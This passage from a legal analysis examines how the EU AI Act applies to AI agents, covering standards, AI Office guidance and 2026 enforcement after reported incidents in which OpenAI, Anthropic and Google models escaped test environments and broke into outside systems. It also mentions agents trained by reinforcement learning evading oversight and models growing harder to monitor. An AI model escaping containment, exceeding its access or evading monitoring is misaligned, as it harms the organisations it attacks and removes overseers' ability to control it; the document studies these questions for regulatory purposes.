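In *AI Agents Under EU Law* (April 2026), Luca Nannini and eight co-authors instead regard the lack of a legal definition of "agent" as deliberate, because the Act regulates systems by function and lawmakers did not want to revise it whenever software architecture changed. An agent's legal obligations depend on the field in which it works, its external actions and the people whose rights it affects. Nannini and colleagues therefore advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons.

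This approach doesn't make compliance easy. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, may lead agents to evade oversight. They also examine drift, the gradual change in an agent's behaviour as it accumulates memory and adjusts to feedback. The Act allows some adaptation after sale, but a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment can count as a "substantial modification" and require a new assessment. No one can tell whether an agent needs to be reassessed unless the changes in its behaviour can be traced. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

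Both groups think that some agents cannot comply. Gardhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the Act is ill-suited to agents, while Nannini and colleagues think the law is clear enough and such agents do not belong on the market for high-risk uses. The second position fits product safety law better. If a manufacturer cannot show that its pacemaker is safe, regulators keep it off the market rather than conclude that the safety rules are out of date. This position also gives companies a reason to make agents traceable, but it depends on authorities being willing to refuse products that many customers already use.

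Cost is an objection to either position. Gardhouse and colleagues note that effective oversight can be expensive and can undermine an agent's main selling point, that it works without supervision. An employer would gain little from the hiring agent if it had to approve every step, but Article 14 does not require that. A provider could let the agent read and sort applications freely and require approval only before it rejects anyone. This would slow the employer somewhat at the point where a mistake harms an applicant most. The objection is stronger where nearly every action is consequential, but unsupervised agents are also hardest to justify in those uses.

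### Standards and guidance

Gardhouse and Oueslati propose two remedies that would not change the Act's text. For providers of high-risk systems, they want harmonised standards that explicitly cover agents, including how to meet the oversight duty for an autonomous system, how to manage data that an agent collects continuously, and how to judge accuracy and robustness in open-ended tasks. A useful oversight standard might, for example, specify which kinds of action need a person's approval.

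These standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was a confidential working draft at the start of the year. Nannini and colleagues infer from its scope that it must deal with autonomous systems that act in many steps, and they cite public statements in which the standards bodies recognise agents as a distinct challenge. But The Future Society predicted in its report that the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. If the process fails, the Commission can issue its own binding technical specifications.

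The second remedy is guidance from the AI Office for providers of models with systemic risk, whose duties already apply. Gardhouse and Oueslati want it to explain how far these providers must foresee the use of their models in agents, what protection against loss of control is adequate for an agent, and who is responsible for harm that arises only when agents interact. Such guidance could lead providers to supply better controls to the companies that build on their models, but it would not create an Article 14 duty for the coding agent.

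Nannini and colleagues report that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. In July the European Commission was still promising only to monitor developments and consider strategies "if need be", though the AI Office had invited bids for technical work that includes evaluating the safety and security of agents. The Commission is also preparing guidelines on Article 25 and on compliance with the high-risk requirements. On 16 November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as a possible subject for future advice, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

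## Enforcement after agents breached outside systems (August to December 2026)

Article 14 will not apply before December 2027, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of GPAI model providers since 2 August 2026. Providers had already owed these duties for a year, as Tech Policy Press notes, but the Commission could not investigate providers, order corrections or impose fines before that date. By October its AI Office was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems.

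### The AI Office's powers

The Commission's powers become more severe from one article to the next. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the provider of a GPAI model. If that information is not enough to determine whether the provider complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it demand access to the model and evaluate it, using its own staff or independent experts. Article 93 lets it request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

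Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that ignores these requests, gives misleading information, refuses access, or breaches its duties intentionally or negligently. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of this works like the stop button in Article 14. A recall takes a whole model off the market, but it doesn't let anyone interrupt a single agent, and it has no obvious effect on a model the provider hasn't released.

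The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The news agency Agence Europe, counting more broadly, reports that 40 of the Office's 140 staff work on AI safety and that the EU's cybersecurity agency provides support. The first information requests went to more than 30 providers, so the unit has roughly one evaluator per provider.

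### The breaches

In May 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Tech Policy Press described the July breach as the first reported case of its kind, so the May incident had evidently not become public.

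Anthropic reported that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. By 1 August, the Commission was discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic (ARY News, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026). On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

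Article 14 would not have applied in any of these cases, because the companies were running internal tests and the article covers systems that a provider sells or puts into service. The agents were also not high-risk, because Annex III has no entry for testing an agent's cybersecurity skills. The postponement made no difference to the OpenAI and Anthropic breaches, which happened before even the original starting date for Annex III systems, 2 August 2026.

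That leaves the systemic risk duties in Article 55. When enforcement began, the Commission said the risks they cover include loss of control, according to Fortune (2026). By signing the Code of Practice, OpenAI and Anthropic also promised to reassess risks after a serious incident and add safeguards if necessary.

When an agent breaks out of a test, its developer has failed to direct it reliably, which is part of the Code's definition of loss of control. The European Commission also calls the incidents loss of control. A breach that staff can end once they notice it is much less serious than the worst cases the Code's drafters had in mind, such as a model that resists every attempt to shut it down. But the duty to assess the risk applies even if the worst case has not happened.

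### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Lawyers disagree about whether Article 55 applied to these models. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before they go on the market or into service. Other EU law still applies to such work, and the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act's definition of a GPAI model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

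Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks it is "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built on concepts such as "placing on the market", and that using the AI Office's powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

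The Commission takes a much broader view. It told Soares that the duties to assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It can begin many months before release.

The Act's recitals give this view some support. Recital 97 states that the relevant obligations should always apply to GPAI models with systemic risk, and Recital 114 calls for evaluations before a model first goes on the market and for measures along its entire lifecycle. A duty to evaluate a model before release would make little sense if the provider owed nothing until release. But a company could reply that the Act only requires it to have finished this work by release, and that the Commission may check only then. Recitals also help interpret the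 Act's articles, including Article 2(8), but do not override them.

An unnamed Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission likens such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the OpenAI incident affected customers in the EU.

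The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but it is a weak legal argument. Article 2(8) depends on whether someone has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and breaking into a company's servers does neither. The exception for real-world testing seems more relevant because the agents did reach real systems, but an accidental escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect reliable data.

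The Commission may have another argument. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument concerns what the company did beforehand, such as whether it had considered that the model might leave the test environment. The argument still has to overcome the exemption, because the assessment took place before release.

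The Commission would have a stronger case if the model were already on sale. Article 2(8) covers only activity before release, so a provider that tests a model it already sells cannot rely on it in the same way. A provider that releases a model after an escape must have a risk assessment that takes the escape into account. Each model's release date is therefore important, and Euronews reports that both companies' incidents happened before the models were on the EU market. These arguments do not apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research and never sells.

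Gori also points to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers compensation for damage from defective products. It lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach seems better, because almost any developer could truthfully say that it did not want an escape.

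### Powers, staff and possible remedies

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who was a lead negotiator on the Act, believes the AI Office already has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He told Soares that it can obtain access to models, run independent evaluations, require mitigation and ultimately restrict or recall dangerous models. He would not ban research, but he wants clearer rules, with fines large enough to deter companies from behaving irresponsibly.

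The staffing figures support his concern about resources. But he refers to restricting or recalling models "placed on the EU market", so his argument doesn't establish what the Office can do about a model still in testing. More evaluators would help the Office investigate but would not change the scope of Article 2(8).

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab, considers market restriction one of the Act's strongest tools, but thinks a provider could easily avoid it by saying that it has fixed the problem or replaced the model. He would rather ask which powers can prevent the next incident. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the Code, and wants regulators to clarify what mitigation they could require, perhaps including limits on a model's internet access until the provider has dealt with its safety problems.

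Such a limit would suit these incidents better than a recall, since a company can apply it to a model it has never sold. It resembles the permissions that The Future Society recommended in 2025. But it would make some tests less realistic, because customers will often run the finished agent online. Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation of a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a request would depend on those 36 people.

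### Requests for information

By 21 September the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, asking how providers protect their models against security threats, allow independent outside testing and monitor models after release. Separately, it pressed providers that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Risto Uuk, head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, called the requests "a necessary first step" but said they were not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

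Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave more detail on 9 October at a special meeting of the AI Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report adds that the experts warned of inadequate security and safety practices at leading developers and feared that many incidents go unreported.

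The RubyGems incident supports that fear. Soares records that the Commission has admitted OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required. This also bears on the legal dispute, because OpenAI may not have owed a report if Article 2(8) exempts everything that happens in testing. The Commission's position makes sense only if at least some of the provider's duties apply before release. It is unclear whether the Commission could fine OpenAI, since the incident took place in May and the power to fine providers began in August.

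On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the breaches. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The August powers are a practical gain here because a company can choose what to disclose voluntarily, but risks a fine if it answers a formal request with incomplete or misleading information.

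In November the Commission's questions became better known, and may have become more specific. According to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises, it asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, which bears directly on human oversight.

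The Future Society, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. In an open letter to the European Council, they called for the full range of measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to verify what providers declare about their computing power and test results. This may matter as much as the enforcement measures, because an incident that a company doesn't report is hard to investigate.

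On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any finding that either company broke the law.

### The advisers' statement

On 16 November, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group published a joint statement on AI, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. They argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They would let lower-risk applications progress faster, but want human oversight, stricter testing and better safeguards for any deployment that is high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to undo. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems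 independently of the companies that develop them.

This differs from Article 14, which relies on intended purpose to decide where oversight belongs. A coding agent that can delete a live database would need human oversight under the advisers' criteria. But the statement has no legal force and relies chiefly on implementing and enforcing the AI Act and other existing laws. It also refers to deployments, so it does not clearly cover an agent that escapes while its developer is testing it.
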